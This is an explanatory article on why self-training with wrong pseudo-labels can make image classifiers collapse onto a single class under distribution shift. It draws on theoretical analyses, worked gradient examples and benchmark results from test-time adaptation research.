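# How wrong pseudo-labels make self-training collapse under distribution shift, and why they cost more than missing labels

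## Self-training, pseudo-labels and the ways a label can fail

Self-training is a way to improve a machine-learning model with unlabelled data. A model that has learned a task from labelled examples predicts labels for new ones, then trains on those predictions as though they were correct. In their survey *Self-Training*, Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) count it among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. It is attractive because labelling takes human time, while raw data are usually plentiful. But some of the predictions are wrong, and training on a wrong prediction makes the model more confident in it. If enough of the errors favour the same label, the model can end up predicting that label for almost every input.

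### One round of the loop

Take an image classifier with three classes. For each image the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the three logits into probabilities that add up to one. A round of self-training then goes like this:

1. The model predicts class probabilities for the unlabelled images.
2. For each image, the most probable class becomes the pseudo-label. Most methods drop images whose top probability falls below some threshold.
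3. The model trains on the pseudo-labels, together with any true labels that are available.
4. The updated model goes back to step 1.

The teacher is the model that produces the labels and the student is the model that trains on them, though the two are often copies of one network. Classical self-training keeps the original labelled data in the training set throughout, so the student always has some reliable labels to learn from. Test-time adaptation, which updates a model after deployment, usually can't use that data.

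Lee's 2013 pseudo-label method popularised self-training in deep learning by simply taking the class with the highest predicted probability as the label, which is called a hard pseudo-label. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compares it with soft pseudo-labels and entropy minimisation. If the teacher's probabilities for an image are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the hard label is (1, 0, 0), while the soft label keeps (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as the student's target. Entropy minimisation uses no separate teacher and trains the model to make its own probabilities more lopsided. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when one class has all the probability, so lowering it raises the model's confidence.

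In offline adaptation, the model gets the whole target set in advance and can go over it repeatedly before making its final predictions. In online adaptation, batches arrive one at a time, and the model updates and makes predictions as it goes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) links the online setting to a higher risk of collapse, especially when batches are small or successive inputs resemble each other. In continual adaptation, the model is also never reset between environments, so it carries errors learned in one into the next.

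### Data that have shifted

Models usually need adapting because the new data differ from the training data. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driving system trained in clear weather that has to work in fog or snow. The cars and pedestrians are the same kinds of objects, but they look different in the images. Class frequencies can shift as well. A medical classifier trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients may be used in a region where the disease is much more common. Real shifts often combine changes in appearance and class frequency.

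Under distribution shift, pseudo-labels get worse where the model most needs to adapt, yet self-training often still works. Rusak and colleagues adapted a standard network, ResNet-50, to ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial blur, noise and weather effects. A noise-tolerant form of hard pseudo-labelling cut the benchmark's error score from 76.7% to 50.5%. A model that is wrong about a large share of its inputs can therefore still improve by training on its own predictions, and any explanation of collapse has to be consistent with this.

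### Precision and coverage

Suppose the model is given 1,000 unlabelled images, assigns pseudo-labels to the 600 it is most confident about, and gets 540 of those right. Its coverage is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. Its precision is 540 out of 600, or 90%, so the noise rate is 10%. That leaves 60 images with a wrong label and 400 with no label.

A stricter threshold normally raises precision but lowers coverage. Precision rises only if more confident predictions are more likely to be correct, which may not hold under shift. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased. In deployment, precision can only be estimated, because counting the 540 correct labels among the 600 accepted requires true labels.

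### What one label does

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the model a little at a time in whatever direction lowers a loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. Write zⱼ for the logit of class j, pⱼ for its probability, and yⱼ for the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The loss then equals log Σ exp(zₖ) minus the logit of the labelled class, and differentiating it gives

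∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ − yⱼ

The gradient on the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the label. Gradient descent moves against this gradient, so each step raises the labelled class's logit and lowers every other one (*Be Careful What You Smooth For*, 2023), whether or not the label is correct.

Suppose the true class of the earlier image, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, is class 2, while the model's pseudo-label is class 1. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, under different training signals.

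| Training signal | Change in the logits | Probabilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hard pseudo-label (class 1) | +0.5, −0.3, −0.2 | 0.68, 0.18, 0.14 |
| True label (class 2) | −0.5, +0.7, −0.2 | 0.28, 0.56, 0.15 |
| Entropy minimisation | +0.17, −0.05, −0.12 | 0.56, 0.27, 0.17 |
| Soft pseudo-label from an identical teacher | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| No label | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |

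The wrong label cuts the true class's probability from 0.30 to 0.18. Entropy minimisation pushes in the same direction, about a third as strongly. Its row uses a formula derived in *CAMA* (Kang and Guo, 2026), which gives the push on each logit as pₖ(log pₖ + H). This push is always largest for the class that is already most probable.

A missing label contributes no training step. In the thresholded loss in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a factor of zero removes the image. The model's prediction for that image still changes, because in real training, labels on other images change weights that all images share. Each label for class 1 also pushes down the predictions for classes 2 and 3 on the labeled image. If class 2 never appears among the pseudo-labels, no label pushes its prediction up. The harm from a missing label therefore depends on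 which labels are present.

Papers disagree about whether soft labels work better than hard ones. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) argues for soft labels because they still carry information when the hard label is wrong, here the 0.3 for the true class. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) also got better results with soft labels in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Rusak and colleagues found the reverse on a held-out part of ImageNet-C, where soft labels reduced the unadapted model's error score from 69.5% to 60.1% and hard labels reduced it to 53.8%. Part of the reason is probably that a soft label from a teacher identical to the student gives no training signal, as the zeros in the soft-label row show. The student learns only to the extent that the two differ or other data change it, so soft labels protect against errors partly by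 slowing all learning. Arazo and colleagues also had true labels to change the student, while Rusak and colleagues had none.

The gradient on the labelled logit has magnitude 1 − p, so a prediction made at 0.5 confidence produces a gradient ten times as large as one made at 0.95. *Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) identifies this as a cause of accumulating error, because uncertain predictions are most often wrong. This is a good reason to use a confidence threshold, at least while the model makes its mistakes with low confidence.

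### Confirmation bias

In the next round, the model that has just learned the error produces the labels. It now gives the wrong class a probability of 0.68, so the pseudo-label is class 1 again. A second training step raises that probability to 0.78, and a third raises it to 0.83. A filter that accepts only predictions above 0.8 would have rejected this image at the start but would now accept it, even though the evidence in the image hasn't changed.

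Arazo and colleagues call this overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels confirmation bias, and they measured its effect on unshifted data. With 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, plain pseudo-labelling had an error of 11.40%. The error fell to 7.16% when they trained on blends of pairs of images and their labels, which keeps the network from becoming overconfident. With only 500 true labels, blending left the error at 32.10%, and they had to guarantee a minimum number of truly labelled images in every training batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) adds that the early rounds matter most, since much of the overfitting to wrong labels may happen then.

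Self-training on a single image can't correct a wrong pseudo-label. Kang and Guo prove that an entropy step on the logits widens the gap between the top class and every other class, so the top class never changes. The hard-label formula has the same effect. The correction has to come from true labels, if there are any, or from other images through the shared weights. If most images that resemble the mislabeled image have the right label, their steps can outweigh its own and move it across the decision boundary.

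### Random and systematic error

Whether the neighbours help depends on how the errors are distributed, which precision doesn't measure. Suppose the 600 pseudo-labels from before cover ten classes with 60 images each. In one case, the 60 errors are spread evenly and at random. Each class loses six images and gains six, so it still has 60 labels, 54 of them right. A mislabelled dog's neighbours are then mostly dogs labelled "dog", and training on them pushes the model towards predicting "dog" for it too.

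In the other case, all 60 errors are dogs labelled "cat". Precision is still 90%, but "cat" now has 120 labels, half of them wrong, and "dog" has none. No correctly labelled dogs remain to offset the errors. Because the error is systematic, collecting ten times as many images would only produce ten times as many mislabelled dogs. Averaging several predictions doesn't remove the error either if they all share the same bias.

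Distribution shift tends to produce systematic label errors. Fog, for example, affects every image, so if it makes one class look like another, the model repeats the same mistake across many images. In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in a network's internal feature space. The network maps images of each class to a cluster of nearby points, and a fixed boundary separates the clusters. Under shift, some clusters move across the boundary while others stay in place, so the model assigns images from some classes to neighbouring ones. This causes prediction bias, a gap between how often the model predicts a class and how often the class occurs. The researchers took a classifier trained to detect tumours in breast-tissue images from one hospital and tested it on images from another. Normal images made up 49.6% of the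 new set, but before any adaptation the classifier labelled 85.0% of the set as normal.

That timing is important. The skew was there before self-training began, so the first pseudo-labels already contained it.

### What counts as collapse

After entropy minimisation, the same classifier called every image normal. Tumours still made up half the data. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, give a formal definition that fits the case. A model has collapsed if there is some non-empty set of classes S such that the true label still falls in S with positive probability,

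Pr(Yₜ ∈ S) > 0

while the probability that the model predicts anything in S goes to zero as adaptation proceeds,

Pr(Ŷₜ ∈ S) → 0

Here Yₜ is the true label at step t and Ŷₜ is the predicted one. The first condition excludes harmless cases, such as a traffic camera that reports no cyclists at three in the morning because the road is empty. The definition also covers partial collapse. A thousand-class model that no longer predicts forty of its classes has collapsed on those forty, even if its overall accuracy looks respectable. A two-class model can't collapse partially, because once it loses one class it predicts the other for every input. Hoang and colleagues derive the equations for this case in a simple two-cluster model.

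Both of these papers call the failure "model collapse", a term better known for a different problem in generative models, such as those that produce text or images. When these models train on their own output over successive generations, that output becomes less varied, and rare material tends to disappear first. The two problems are related because in both a model trains on something it produced. In the generative case the training examples themselves are synthetic, whereas in self-training the inputs stay real and just as varied, and only the labels come from the model.

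Hoang and colleagues think a collapsed model cannot recover unless it is reset to its original weights. The gradient formula shows why, at least when training uses only hard pseudo-labels. If the model never predicts a class, that class never becomes a pseudo-label, so every training label pushes its score further down.

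## A two-cluster classifier that loses one of its classes

The gradient formula explains why a lost class stays lost, but not how an accurate model loses one. To study that, Hoang and colleagues built a two-class classifier simple enough to analyse with algebra. Its inputs are single numbers, and it learns only from its own pseudo-labels.

### The model and its errors

Each input is a point on a line. Class 0 inputs form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster around a mean μ₀, and class 1 inputs form another around μ₁. Fixed shares p₀ and p₁ of the inputs belong to class 0 and class 1. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each cluster, and it gives each new input the label of the cluster most likely to have produced it. If the variances are equal, that is the cluster with the nearer mean. At the start, all the estimates are exactly right.

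When a batch arrives, the classifier labels it and then moves each stored mean towards the average of the inputs that just received that label. For class 0,

new mean = (1 − α) × old mean + α × average of the inputs labelled 0

where α is a small number such as 0.05. The variances follow the same rule. This copies a common design for neural networks, in which the teacher is a running average of past students.

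Left alone, the classifier stays close to the truth. To imitate a difficult stream of data, Hoang and colleagues take some of the class 1 inputs that it has labelled correctly and flip their pseudo-labels to 0. They never flip a 0 to a 1. The main quantity in their analysis is

ε = Pr(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0)

which is the share of predicted zeros that are really ones. They call it the false negative rate, but its usual name is the false omission rate. A false negative rate normally means the share of true ones that a model labels 0. Suppose there are 500 inputs of each class, and the model labels all the zeros correctly but also labels 56 of the ones as 0. Then ε is 56 out of 556, or 10%, while the false negative rate in the usual sense is 56 out of 500, or 11%.

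Since every true zero gets the label 0, true zeros make up a share 1 − ε of the predicted zeros. The share of all inputs that the model labels 0 is therefore

p̂₀ = p₀ / (1 − ε)

This formula implies Lemma 1, which is that the model collapses onto class 0 if and only if ε rises to p₁. ε can't rise further, because a model that labels everything 0 is wrong only about the examples in class 1.

How serious a given ε is therefore depends on the class balance. With balanced classes, an ε of 0.1 means that the model labels 56% of inputs as 0, which is a mild bias. If ones make up only a tenth of the data, the same ε means that the model no longer predicts them.

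### A steady error rate shifts the model by a limited amount

The flipped inputs come from around μ₁, so they pull the average of the predicted zeros towards it. That average is (1 − ε)μ₀ + εμ₁. Let d be the distance from the tracked mean of class 0 to μ₁. Theorem 1 bounds how d changes in one step:

dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ α p₀ ( |μ₀ − μ₁| − dₜ₋₁ / (1 − εₜ) )

If the bracket is negative, the tracked mean moves closer to the other cluster. As long as the tracked mean lies between the two true means, the two sides are equal, so the bracket also determines where the movement stops.

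With means of 0 and 4, balanced classes, α = 0.05 and a constant ε of 0.1, d starts at 4 and the bracket at 4 − 4/0.9 = −0.44, so the tracked mean moves by 0.011 in the first step. The steps shrink to zero as the tracked mean approaches 0.4, where d is 3.6 and the bracket is 4 − 3.6/0.9 = 0. The tracked mean covers half of its remaining distance about every 25 batches and never passes 0.4.

Each constant value of ε has its own resting point:

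| ε | Share of inputs labelled 0 | Resting point of the class 0 mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 2.0 |

Only the bottom row is a collapse, so the model has to move down the table to get there. Corollary 1 is meant to give the condition for this. Over some stretch of steps, ε must satisfy

p₁ ≥ εₜ > 1 − dₜ₋₁ / |μ₀ − μ₁|

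The right-hand inequality is the condition for the tracked mean to keep moving, but it isn't sufficient for collapse. With ε fixed at 0.1, d approaches 3.6 from above without reaching it, so the inequality holds at every step, yet the model continues to label 44% of inputs as 1. Collapse also requires ε to keep rising until it equals p₁, a condition Hoang and colleagues state beside the corollary.

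### How the drift raises the error rate

The theorem treats ε as given, but in a real self-training loop ε depends on the current model and can rise as the model drifts.

Suppose both clusters have a variance of 1. At the start, the boundary between the labels is halfway between the means, at 2, and 2.3% of class 1 points fall on the wrong side. After the model has settled at ε = 0.1, the class 0 mean is 0.4, and its variance has grown to 2.44 because the cluster now includes some points near 4. A wider cluster covers more of the line, so the boundary moves to about 2.41, and 5.5% of class 1 points fall on the wrong side. The model makes these mistakes without any flipping. They add to ε, which shifts the mean further and moves the boundary again.

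This feedback can stop before the model collapses. Suppose someone flips the labels of a fixed 10% of the correctly labelled class 1 inputs in every batch, and the batches are large enough for sampling noise to average out. For clusters at 0 and 4, ε starts at 0.11. Repeated updates raise it to about 0.15, where it settles, with the class 0 mean near 0.48 and the boundary near 2.64. About 18% of the class 1 inputs then have the wrong label. The feedback stops because few inputs lie between the clusters, so each shift of the boundary mislabels fewer new class 1 inputs than the last.

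Hoang and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which the clusters had means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1, so they overlapped heavily. Each update used a batch of only ten inputs. They ran 6,000 inputs through the classifier, with α at 0.05, and flipped the labels of 10% of the correctly labelled ones. Both ε and the share of inputs labelled 0 rose until the two clusters had merged into one. Without the flips, the same classifier kept both clusters.

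By Lemma 2, the merged cluster has mean p₀μ₀ + p₁μ₁ and variance p₀σ₀² + p₁σ₁² + p₀p₁(μ₀ − μ₁)², the same as the whole data set. In the simulation, the mean is 1 and the variance is 2. The absorbing cluster therefore stops at the overall mean, before reaching the other class, and widens until it covers the whole data set.

The mixture model is less useful for explaining why a collapsed model can't recover. In the proofs, the class 1 cluster keeps its true mean and variance even after it stops receiving inputs. With clusters at 0 and 4, an input at 4 would still be about three times as likely under the class 1 cluster as under the merged one, so the classifier would start predicting class 1 again if the flips stopped. In a neural network, by contrast, hard labels keep pushing the lost class's score down.

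### Twenty visits to the same environments

Hoang and colleagues then looked for the same slow failure in real networks. They argue that conditions recur for a deployed system, as day and night do for a surveillance camera, whereas earlier tests of test-time adaptation usually went through a set of environments only once. They therefore ran each method through the same corrupted images 20 times. The images came from CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes, and ImageNet-C. Most images in each batch belonged to a few classes, as they would in a real video stream.

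The table gives error rates in percent. PeTTA is the method Hoang and colleagues propose. RoTTA and TRIBE are adaptation methods from other groups, and RDumb resets the model to its original weights after every 1,000 images.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
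| RoTTA | 24.6 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| RDumb | 31.1 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

Judged on a single pass, RoTTA would have looked like a clear success on both benchmarks. On CIFAR-10-C, it was still slightly better than no adaptation on the sixth visit, but worse from the seventh. On ImageNet-C, its error fell to 61.8% by the third visit, then rose to almost 100%. TRIBE was the best method in the table on CIFAR-10-C but failed completely on ImageNet-C.

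The collapsed RoTTA model on CIFAR-10-C labelled most vehicles "airplane" and nearly every animal "deer". Classes that were close together in the original network's feature space were the most likely to merge. This fits the mixture model, where overlapping clusters have more points near the boundary.

PeTTA measures how far the model has drifted, since ε can't be computed without true labels. For each class, it keeps a running average of the network's internal features for images given that label, and compares it with the average for the same class in the source data. It converts the difference into a score γ between 0 and 1. As γ rises, PeTTA strengthens a penalty that keeps the weights near their original values, and slows the teacher's updates by multiplying their rate by 1 − γ. A separate anchor loss penalises predictions that differ from the original model's.

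Much of the benefit seems to come from the anchor loss. Without either safeguard, the average error over 20 visits to CIFAR-10-C was 42.6%. It was 42.0% with a weight penalty of fixed strength, 25.4% with the anchor loss alone, and 22.8% with the full method. On ImageNet-C, the error was 68.1% with the anchor loss alone and 60.5% with the full method.

Drift is an imperfect substitute for ε, though. In the two-cluster example, a class 0 mean of 0.4 is a mild bias if the classes are balanced, but a total collapse if ones are a tenth of the data. Adapting to a new environment can also require a large drift. PeTTA also needs feature statistics from the source distribution, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of penalty can't guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

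### When the same loop removes errors

In the mixture model, new wrong labels are added from outside in every round, regardless of what the classifier has learned. If the only wrong labels are the classifier's own, self-training can reduce them, and several theorems give conditions under which it does.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove such a result for neural networks. They call two images neighbours if small changes, such as a crop or a slight distortion, can make them coincide. Their main assumption is expansion. For any sufficiently small part of a class, the neighbourhood of that part within the class must be at least c times as large. They also assume that few images have neighbours in another class. Call the share that do δ. The student has to match the pseudo-labels while giving neighbouring images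 the same label. If fewer than a third of the examples in every class have wrong pseudo-labels, and c is above 3, the best such student satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × δ

With c = 6 and a teacher that is wrong about 15% of each class, the bound is 6% plus 2.4δ.

The proof formalises the idea that neighbours with correct pseudo-labels can correct an error. Suppose the student keeps a set of wrong labels. Since it gives neighbours the same label, it must also mislabel the images around that set whose pseudo-labels are correct. By expansion, those images outnumber the set, so the student would contradict more pseudo-labels by keeping the errors than by fixing them. Plain self-training has no explicit rule that neighbours must agree, although training on altered copies of each image approximates one. The result also describes only the best possible student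 after one round. It doesn't establish whether gradient descent finds that student or what happens over hundreds of rounds.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives a different guarantee. It considers a linear classifier whose score has a useful part and a spurious part. The spurious feature correlates with the label in the source data but is pure noise in the target data. The paper proves that minimising entropy on the target data can drive the weight on the spurious feature to zero, even though the loss has no term that targets that feature.

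Training can either reduce or increase the model's reliance on noise, because the loss falls as a score moves away from zero in either direction. For an input with a strong useful signal, noise sometimes pushes the score further from zero and sometimes back towards it. The loss curve is convex in that region, so a push towards zero raises the loss more than an equal push outward lowers it, and reducing the noise lowers the loss on average. For an input with almost no useful signal, any push away from zero lowers the loss, so training increases the reliance on noise. Which effect is stronger depends on how many inputs the starting model already scores confidently using the useful signal.

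For self-training to help, the initial classifier must do considerably better than chance. Chen and colleagues coloured handwritten digits so that colour matched the digit with 95% probability in the source data and was random in the target data. A network trained on the source data had 82% accuracy on the target data, and self-training raised it to 91%. When the probability of a match in the source data was 97%, the network relied more on colour and started at 72%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. Self-training then lowered its accuracy to 67%.

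Self-training also needs some structure in the unlabelled data. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training*, Oymak and Gulcu (2020) study two classes on opposite sides of a boundary, with added noise. They prove that when inputs can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary and the two classes together form a single bell curve, a linear classifier refitted to its own labels by least squares keeps exactly the same direction at any confidence threshold, so its predictions don't change. If there is a margin, meaning a minimum distance between each class and the boundary before the noise is added, refitting improves the direction, provided that the noise is small enough and the starting direction is good enough.

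Even without a margin, Oymak and Gulcu improve the classifier by penalising large weights or by stopping after one gradient step. With noise of the same spread as the signal, one step reduces the classifier's angle from the ideal direction from 45° to about 27°. This works because the data vary most along the direction that separates the classes, and regularised training favours directions of high variation. If a shift made something else vary more, such as the brightness of the background, the same bias would presumably turn the classifier towards that feature.

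### Unequal classes and too many rounds

A classifier can also learn the right direction for separating two classes and still end up assigning every input to one of them. In *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, Takahashi (2026) analyses self-training on two Gaussian clusters in many dimensions, with a new unlabelled batch in each round. The classifier assigns each input x to a class by the sign of w·x + B, where w is a set of weights and B is a constant called the bias term. After many rounds, self-training comes close to the accuracy of training on the same amount of correctly labelled data if the classes are equally common, but a gap remains if one class is rarer.

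Takahashi traces the gap to the relative sizes of w and B. Training includes a penalty that shrinks w slightly in every round but doesn't apply to B, and soft pseudo-labels from the previous model don't restore w's size. Takahashi derives the whole path for a squared loss. The direction of w converges to the ideal one while its length goes to zero, and B converges to a generally nonzero value. Eventually B outweighs w·x for practically every input, and the classifier gives all of those inputs the same label.

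Careful tuning avoids this end point by keeping the penalty very small, but then the direction improves too slowly. Takahashi makes two changes that together nearly match the accuracy of training on true labels, even when the rare class is only 20% of the data. One keeps B at the value learned from the true labels, and the other gradually turns soft pseudo-labels into hard ones, which makes w grow again. These calculations assume that the labelled and unlabelled data come from the same distribution. If class frequencies changed between source and target, a value of B fixed on the source data could be wrong.

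Repeated self-training can erase what a model has learned, even when no round adds new errors to the labels. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows this for linear regression with more weights than training examples. Only the original labels contain noise. In each later round, a student trains on the teacher's exact outputs for a fresh set of inputs. There are fewer inputs than weights, so the inputs can't determine the weights along every direction, and the student loses what the teacher had learned along the others.

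This removes noise quickly because noise is spread over all directions, but it removes signal slowly if the signal lies along a direction in which the data vary strongly. Suppose there are twice as many weights as examples, and the inputs have 25 times as much variance along the signal direction as along the others. In each round, the error inherited from the noisy labels halves, while the signal is multiplied by 25/26. After five rounds of self-training, about 3% of that error and 79% of the signal remain. After 50 rounds, that error is negligible, but only 14% of the signal is left.

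The test error therefore falls at first and later rises, so there is a best time to stop training. In the limit, the model predicts zero for every input. Wu and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve when they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with a moderate amount of noise in the initial labels. With more initial noise, the useful phase lasted longer. In this theory, weak signals disappear first, so a class that depends on a subtle feature would probably be at greater risk than one that depends on an obvious feature.

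### What a severe shift breaks

The denoising results assume a starting model that is already mostly right, and Wei and colleagues require this within every class. A severe shift breaks that condition first. The breast-tissue classifier described earlier called so many images normal that it must have mislabelled at least 70% of the tumours, even if it recognised every normal image. Wei and colleagues' theorem allows less than a third. In the mixture model, with "normal" as class 0, ε was at least 0.42 before any adaptation, and it cannot exceed 0.504, the share of tumours in the data. The classifier therefore started most of the way down the table, without a long feedback loop.

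The other conditions may still hold after such a shift, and that can make things worse. A cluster of tumour images can stay compact and well separated from the normal images while the whole cluster moves across the old boundary. The neighbours of a mislabelled tumour are then mostly mislabelled too. A student that gives neighbours the same label would tend to relabel as normal the minority of tumours that the teacher got right, because expansion reinforces whichever label most of the cluster already has. A shift in small steps may avoid this if the model can adjust before most of a cluster has crossed the boundary.

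High overall precision doesn't guarantee that the theorem applies, because its limit of one third on wrong labels holds for each class separately. The earlier example of dogs labelled "cat" has a precision of 90% but exceeds the limit, because every dog has the wrong label.

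## Image classifiers that assign every image to one class

Nielen and colleagues took a classifier trained on clear photographs and ran it on pictures with heavy artificial fog. The pictures came from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. The classifier labelled 25.5% of the foggy pictures "geyser", although only 0.2% showed geysers. After they adapted it by entropy minimisation, it labelled 99.3% of them "geyser". They tentatively suggest that fog gives any picture some of the visual statistics of a geyser.

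Other shifts did much less damage. The table shows the most over-predicted class in four of the tests, including tests of the breast-tissue classifier at two hospitals.

| Shift | Class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, moderate noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
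| ImageNet, heavy fog | geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Entropy minimisation removed most of the skew at hospital 4, but at hospital 5 it increased the skew until the classifier assigned every image to one class. The obvious difference is the size of the prediction bias at the start, and Nielen and colleagues argue that this bias is the root cause of collapse. Four cases are too few to establish a threshold, but other evidence also supports their argument. In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) averaged a network's features across classes and measured how strongly the classifier favoured one class when given that average. Before any adaptation, this bias grew with each of the five severity levels of image corruption.

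### Tightening a merged cluster

The standard form of entropy minimisation at test time comes from *Tent* (2020). For each batch of images, Tent computes the mean entropy of the predictions and takes a gradient step to lower it. This step changes very few of the network's weights. Normalisation layers standardise each internal feature's mean and spread, then multiply the feature by a learned scale and add a learned shift. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that Tent updates only these scales and shifts. The final layer, which turns features into class scores, does not change.

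The decision boundaries therefore stay fixed while the images' features move. Images with similar features receive similar gradients, so they tend to move as a group, away from the nearest boundary. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) calls this cluster refinement, because entropy minimisation tightens the clusters that the predictions already form. If a cluster consists mostly of one class, tightening it draws in outlying images that the model had misclassified, and accuracy improves.

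The same tightening is harmful if the shift has already merged two classes. Nielen and colleagues plotted a hospital failure in which more than half of the tumour images had moved into the "normal" region. Entropy minimisation then tightened the merged region as one cluster, which pulled in the remaining tumour images.

On this account, whether any single prediction is correct matters less than the other predictions that accompany it. *The Entropy Enigma* supports this with experiments that removed images from the adaptation set, in some cases according to their initial entropy. The results suggest that accuracy and entropy on individual images matter less to the method's success than researchers had thought.

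### A worked example with one adjustable bias

A much simpler model shows the amplification in numbers. Take a two-class tissue classifier and freeze everything except one bias per class, a number added to that class's logit for every image. Suppose 85% of the images get a probability of 0.7 for "normal" and the other 15% get 0.4. The mean probability of "normal" is

0.85 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.655

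but the share of hard pseudo-labels that read "normal" is 0.85, because a hard label rounds 0.7 up to 1 and 0.4 down to 0. The gradient on the bias is the average prediction minus the average label, or 0.655 − 0.85 = −0.195, so training raises the bias towards "normal".

One step of size 1 raises the "normal" bias by 0.195 and lowers the "tumour" bias by the same amount. The two groups' probabilities of "normal" become 0.78 and just under 0.50. A second step raises them to 0.81 and 0.55, so every image now has the label "normal". With no "tumour" labels left to oppose it, the "normal" bias keeps rising. Entropy minimisation initially pushes in the same direction, with a strength of 0.137 instead of 0.195.

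Whether a skew grows this way depends on its size and on how far the clusters lie from the decision boundary. Suppose the model gives images in one group a 0.7 probability of being "normal" and images in the other 0.3, and that the training steps are small. Training on hard labels stops once the mean probability of "normal" has risen to the share of "normal" labels. If that share is 62.8%, as at hospital 4, training stops before any label changes. Labels start to change only if the share is above about 76%. Under entropy minimisation, any majority at these probabilities eventually takes every image. If the groups start at 0.95 and 0.05, though, a 62.8% share is stable under entropy minimisation too.

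The bias in this example only rises, so the example can't reproduce the improvement at hospital 4, where adaptation must have changed some images' features differently from others'. Tent also doesn't train class biases, but the shifts in its normalisation layers can have a similar effect. Each shift adds the same amount to a feature in every image, and the fixed final layer converts some of that into higher scores for particular classes.

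### When every image has the same top class

Kang and Guo analyse the end of this process in models such as CLIP, which learn from pairs of images and text. These models classify a picture by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The average cosine between two pictures' features was 0.79 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.92 under heavy noise. Noise squeezes the features into a narrower cone, and the class whose text features lie closest to the middle of that cone gains an advantage on every picture.

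Suppose the squeezing has gone so far that one class, k, ranks first for every image in a batch. Let L be the mean entropy of the batch, which is the loss that Tent minimises. Kang and Guo prove that the mean probability of class k satisfies

p̄ₖ ≥ exp(−L)

Entropy is the average of −log p over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't be smaller than −log p for the most probable class. An image with entropy H therefore has a top probability of at least exp(−H). Averaging over the batch gives the bound, because exp(−x) is convex. Class k must have a mean probability of at least 0.61 at a loss of 0.5, 0.90 at 0.1, and 0.99 at 0.01. The premise that k is every image's top class also tends to persist, since an entropy step on the logits never changes an image's top class, as their lemma on the gradient showed.

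The bound assumes that the model already ranks class k first for every image, which means the hard predictions have already collapsed. The theorem shows only that the probabilities must then collapse onto class k too. It doesn't explain how the share of images in one class grew from 25.5% to 99.3% in the fog example.

Their experiments cover that earlier stage. Tent collapsed on at least some types of corruption for six of the seven models they tried. In those cases, it gave the same label to an average of 61% to 96% of the images, depending on the model, although only 10% belonged to that class. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 version of CLIP fell from 35.1% to 12.1%, close to guessing.

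### Early gains and harder tests

Researchers had good reasons to adopt these methods. Rusak and colleagues found in 2021 that training on a model's own predictions helped across architectures, model sizes and kinds of shift. They cut the ImageNet-C error score of ResNeXt-101, a larger network than ResNet-50, from 66.6% to 43.2%, and that of a model already trained on 300 million images from 28.3% to 22.0%. The gains extended beyond artificial corruption. ResNet-50's error on paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes fell from 63.8% to 54.1%.

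Their noise-tolerant loss helps explain why. If p is the probability the model gives to the label, the usual gradient on the labelled logit is 1 − p. The loss multiplies this by p raised to a power q between 0 and 1, so images the model is unsure about count for less. On held-out corruptions, this gave an error score of 49.7% without a confidence threshold. Ordinary hard labels scored 53.8% without a threshold and 51.9% with the better of the two thresholds they tried.

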